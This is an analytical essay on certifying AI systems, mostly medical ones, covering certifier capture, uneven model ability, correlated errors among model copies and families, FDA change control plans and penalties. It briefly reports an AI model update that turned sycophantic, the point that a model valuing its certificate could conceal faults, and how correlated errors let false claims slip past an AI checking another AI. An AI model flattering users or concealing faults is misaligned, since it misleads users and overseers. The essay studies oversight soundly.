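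*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on buyers. If customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one with the same marketing, a company that spends money on safety can't charge more for it. The paper compares ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act and several voluntary standards, and finds that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. It proposes independent certificates with several tiers, the higher of which require stronger evidence of benefit. Utah could use such a requirement, because a prescription renewal service should be able to show that more patients keep taking the drugs they need.

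| Design | What it certifies | Evidence | What ends or narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | One agent as a bank has set it up | Documents, the bank's tests or an outsider's tests | Expiry, or a change in model, tools, domain or controls |
| Saparning | One use in one country and field | Five scores, backed by a sealed file of evidence | Expiry, incidents, false evidence, changes to the system or new thresholds |
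| Zabolotnii and colleagues | A level of authority in clinical work | Reviewed results at the level below | No stated trigger in the three levels |
| Feng and colleagues | An agent's maximum autonomy | Assessment by a third party | Presumably a change in the agent's tools or setting |
| Papakonstantinou and colleagues | A deployed system and its results | Independent review of safety and benefit | Presumably poor results in continued evaluation |

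These designs differ on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admire LEED, a rating for green buildings that gives partial credit, so a building can earn a certificate without excelling at everything. Konrad, Hsu and Saparning all base the result on the weakest part, at least for risky uses. Partial credit is fine for comparing products that are already safe enough, but it shouldn't be used to determine whether a product is safe enough. For example, a medical AI that greatly improves access to care still needs somebody who can switch it off.

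### Who pays the certifier

Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that an industry can capture the bodies that certify it. A certifier can also fail without any proven corruption, as one did in a European scandal over breast implants.

Hundreds of thousands of women received implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. Under EU law, manufacturers chose and paid a private body to certify that they met the required standards. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In that time, it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

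PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding this from the inspectors. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court convicted the company's founder in 2013. The woman who brought the case before the Court of Justice argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but they had to act on signs of a problem. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it, and French courts have reached different conclusions about whether it was negligent.

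TÜV announced its visits, so PIP knew when it was being tested and behaved well during them. TÜV also relied mostly on evidence about PIP's processes, and the paperwork looked fine. EU rules now require certifiers to carry out at least one surprise audit every five years and to test samples of the product during it. A certifier of AI agents could similarly choose past cases from the live records without warning.

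Surprise audits don't remove certifiers' financial incentive to be lenient. A certifier that refuses too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one, while most of the harm from a bad certificate falls on people who hired neither. Suppose 80% of AI products are safe. A strict certifier passes 95% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones, so about 95% of the products it certifies are safe. A lenient certifier passes 99% of the safe products and 90% of the unsafe ones, so only about 81% of the products it certifies are safe. Since 80% of all products are safe anyway, buyers learn almost nothing from its certificate. Makers of unsafe products would also have good reason to prefer the lenient certifier, which would lower the 81% further.

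Saparning sees control over certification as a commercial advantage and gives Boeing's influence in its dealings with the US aviation regulator as an example. Boeing is a poor example because the regulator had delegated much of the safety work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and a congressional investigation after the two fatal crashes found the regulator's oversight "grossly insufficient". Saparning also expects whoever runs the AI licence to profit once the licence becomes indispensable. The operator would then have a financial incentive to issue more licences, even to applicants it should refuse.

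Insurers have a better incentive, because they lose money when a system they cover does harm. But they can cap or exclude the largest losses, and then have little reason to prevent them. Assessors who work inside AI companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, can publish criticism but can't refuse permission.

A regulator could weaken the link between fees and verdicts by collecting the fees itself and assigning certifiers at random. It could also test the certifiers by giving them some systems with planted faults, without telling them which ones, and publish the results.

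## Where an AI system differs from a licensed person

Much of the design of AI certificates comes from the licensing of people, which relies on facts about people that its rules don't need to state. A doctor who is good at one task is usually good at related ones, other doctors mostly don't share her mistakes, she changes slowly, and she wants to keep her job. An AI system can differ on all of these points, though it is also much easier to test than a doctor.

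### Uneven ability

An exam covers only a small sample of a doctor's work, and examiners assume that somebody who does well on it can handle related problems too. This assumption is weaker for AI, as Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Their experiment involved 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, some of whom used the language model GPT-4 while others worked without AI.

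About half of the consultants did 18 short tasks about developing and selling a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and gave better answers. The other half recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from staff interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and only 60% of those who also had a short lesson in using it did. The average drop across the two GPT-4 groups is the 19 points that Konrad and colleagues cite.

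The firm had adapted the brand problem from cases it uses in job interviews. An employer who had seen a person do the shoe tasks brilliantly would probably have trusted her with the brand problem. The wrong answers were also harder to spot when AI had helped write them. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated these about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence, on a ten-point scale, than wrong answers written without AI.

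The researchers chose the brand problem because they expected GPT-4 to struggle with it, so the experiment shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might well solve the problem. Human skill is uneven too. Consultants who had solved a very similar warm-up problem were only about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main one. Such unevenness is a good reason for hospitals to grant surgeons privileges one procedure at a time, as they do.

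An AI system differs from a licensed person only in degree here, but the difference matters in practice. Medical schools know from long experience which skills go together in people. Nobody has that experience with a new model, so a certifier has to test the model on the exact task, and probably has to repeat the test for the next model.

### What an exam leaves out

An exam question usually contains all the facts needed to answer it, but a patient may not know which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. They asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used their usual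 sources, mostly search engines or health websites.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the fourth group chose the right level of care about as often as those with a model, and they were better at naming conditions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66–73% of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answers.

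A model's scores on medical exam questions were a poor predictor of how well people did with its help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Tests in which another language model played the patient also produced results that were too high and poorly predicted the results with real people.

Doctors learn to ask for missing facts while supervisors watch. A chatbot that has only passed a written exam has not had that training. Having an expert user may not solve the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one, a difference within chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

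All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at getting patients to mention what they have left out. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on benchmarks but doubt that this would automatically help real users. The sensible response is to repeat the trial with each new system and its intended users. The physicians using the model also did worse than the model alone, which is evidence against assuming that a human in charge always makes AI safer.

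### One fault in a thousand copies

A certificate for an AI system may cover millions of decisions by copies running at the same time, whereas a medical licence covers one doctor, who can see a limited number of patients in a day.

Suppose that doctors and an AI system each miss 1% of dangerous drug interactions. A new combination of drugs becomes popular, and 1,000 patients taking it are each seen by a different doctor or a different copy of the system. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, about ten patients come to harm, and the chance of more than 20 is less than 1 in 500. If the copies all have the same knowledge, they either all catch the interaction or all miss it. The average is still ten patients harmed, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

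About 990 of the doctors would notice the danger and could warn the rest. If every copy of the AI system missed it, none could warn the others, and the problem might not be discovered until many patients were in the hospital.

Real doctors and real AI systems fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth:

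n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the average correlation between its members' errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together. For the 1,000 patients, it gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions | Patients harmed: average | Patients harmed: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 10 | 10 |
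| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.39 | 2.6 | 10 | 62 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between practitioners, which might be hard to detect, makes 1,000 of them equivalent to only about 91 independent ones. Copies of one model are probably much more correlated. In simulations by Bean and colleagues, a model advised a simulated patient ten times on each scenario. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the patient chose the right level of care either all ten times or never.

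Doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and if no journal had described the new interaction, most of them would miss it. Some cases are hard for everybody. On questions about obstetrics and gynaecology, *The PERFORM Study* found a correlation of 0.67 between the error patterns of language models and those of medical residents. A shared fault is also easier to correct, because one update can fix every copy, while 1,000 doctors would each have to learn about the interaction. An AI that makes far fewer mistakes on average may still be the better choice.

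Copies of an AI system can fail together in a new situation, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. Even a million good decisions can't show how many copies would fail this way, only that the average error rate is low on the cases that have come up so far. A regulator could limit the damage by capping how many patients depend on one system until it has a record under unusual conditions.

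### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies may do little to protect a hospital from shared faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

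One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who bought both for variety might have got almost none, so a certificate should name the underlying model as well as the product. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a different company or architecture is a weak sign of independence.

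Voting doesn't help much when models share errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found that their nine votes were worth only 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

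Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), though the correlations between pairs predicted only a little over 2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Errors in a test's answer key also make good models appear to fail together, so figures like these may be somewhat too high.

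People seem to be more varied than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

Shared errors matter most when one AI checks another. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

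p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used one method of reading the models' internals and measured average correlations of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. At those values, 4.2% and 3.3% would get past both. Choosing a checker from another family would help a little, but choosing a more accurate one could help much more. In their experiment, using different families cut the share of false claims that got past both models from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

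A person may give a better second opinion than another model would. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) report in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups combining people and AI diagnosed written medical cases most accurately.

Shared judgement can also be unfair to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all the employers used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When each employer chose a model at random, about 20% still got none, compared with 0.3% when employers picked applicants by chance. Picking by chance is an unrealistic standard, since weak applicants should often fail. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants can gain on average when employers share a model, because those with several offers can choose between them. But an applicant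 wrongly rejected by a shared model can't simply try the next employer, so she needs a way to appeal.

### Whether an update is the same practitioner

Doctors change as they learn, age or fall ill, but usually slowly enough for colleagues to notice. An AI system can change overnight for all its users and keep the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. Konrad and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that the problem also occurs outside laboratories.

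Asking whether the updated model is "the same practitioner" is useful only if the answer helps decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Retraining could change that a great deal even if the model keeps its name, while renaming it without changing the weights makes little difference.

The FDA lets the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for three parts: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A newer edition of the guidance, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, keeps this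 approach. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a new make of scanner if the new version finds at least 95% of strokes in a fresh set of scans and does no worse than the old version in any age group. If the new version meets both conditions, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. Otherwise, the company can't release it under the plan. Teaching the software to look for tumours as well would change its intended use, which a plan can't allow.

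Plans can also cover retraining on new data to improve performance, or adjustments for a particular group within the approved population. The FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes in each plan. It will consider updates that the software makes automatically, and versions that adapt to each hospital's patients. Local versions might share fewer faults, but each would need its own record.

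When the manufacturer later applies for another change, the FDA doesn't intend to reassess the changes the manufacturer made under the plan. That saves work but relies heavily on the first review and on the company's own testing. Some devices that win clearance by comparison with an existing device must be compared with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a later version. This guards against the kind of gradual drift that could get past Anthropic's 14-day wait.

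These plans are a good model because the company has to set the pass mark before it sees the results. California's driverless-car permits instead list the changes that do need approval, and software updates are not on the list. The FDA's method works best for a device with one narrow job, though, because retraining a general-purpose language model can alter behaviour that nobody thought to list. A hospital should therefore keep to one exact version of its model, and treat a replacement as a new practitioner until it has passed its own tests.

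### Who fears the penalty

The threat of losing her licence gives a doctor a reason to be careful with each patient. It influences the person who makes the decisions, while she is making them. It doesn't deter every doctor, as Harold Shipman showed, and it can also tempt doctors to hide mistakes.

An AI system has no career or savings to lose. Developers can penalise a model in training, but this changes the model and doesn't give it a threat to remember after deployment. They have no reliable way to make it value its certificate, and might not want to, since a model that valued it would have a reason to conceal its faults.

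The deterrent therefore has to apply to a company. For example, if a manufacturer departs from its change control plan, the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order. Konrad and colleagues require an accountable party, without which the developer, the hospital and the intermediary software firm could each blame the other two.

A penalty deters a company only if it is large enough. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping a test, with a 5% chance that a resulting fault will be traced back to it. A purely financial deterrent would have to exceed $200 million ($10 million divided by 0.05). A company worth only $20 million can't lose more than that, so a larger fine adds no deterrence. Compulsory insurance could fill part of that gap, up to insurers' limits on large losses. Losing permission to operate can also cost a company far more than a fine, as it probably did for Cruise.

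A doctor who fears losing her licence can decide to check a dose again, but a company that fears having its AI system withdrawn can only try to make the system more careful through better training, tests, monitoring and limits. Those efforts improve every copy at once, while a warning to one doctor may change only her behaviour. Withdrawing a system also prevents further harm from it, even if the threat of withdrawal deterred no one.

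### What machines make easier

Examiners can check a model's consistency by running it repeatedly. Bean and colleagues ran each of their ten scenarios 60 times on each model. They could also have changed one detail, such as the patient's sex, to see whether the advice changed. Such a test would catch some of the inconsistency in their trial, where two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each model's 600 answers covered only ten scenarios, however, so they don't count as 600 independent trials.

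Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, meaning both had accepted the same false claim in their written answers. It can't detect the error when a model confidently gets both claims backwards.

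Logs also let researchers correct their own mistakes. Chen found that an automatic marker had misread long-winded answers, lowering one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. Because he had saved the answers, he could mark them all again at no extra cost. But for most of the 67 models he had saved the results without the questions, which ruled out one experiment he might have run. A log contains only what somebody decided to record, and that usually doesn't include what happened to the patient afterwards.

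A company can also replace a faulty model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas nobody can do the same with a doctor. This is a great advantage as long as the company controls the model and something else can do the work. If half of a state's prescriptions depended on one AI, a regulator might hesitate to switch it off even with good reason. Hospitals would need to keep enough trained staff to take over, which would reduce the savings from using the AI.

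The ability to inspect an AI system's internals may eventually be its largest advantage over a licensed person. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims from two models' internals instead of their written answers, the share of false claims accepted by both models fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The internal readings were more accurate, but the two models' errors were at least as correlated as in their written answers. The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internals. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64–66% of the time on new ones. The detector could help an auditor decide which answers a person should check first, but it isn't accurate enough to decide which answers can go unchecked.
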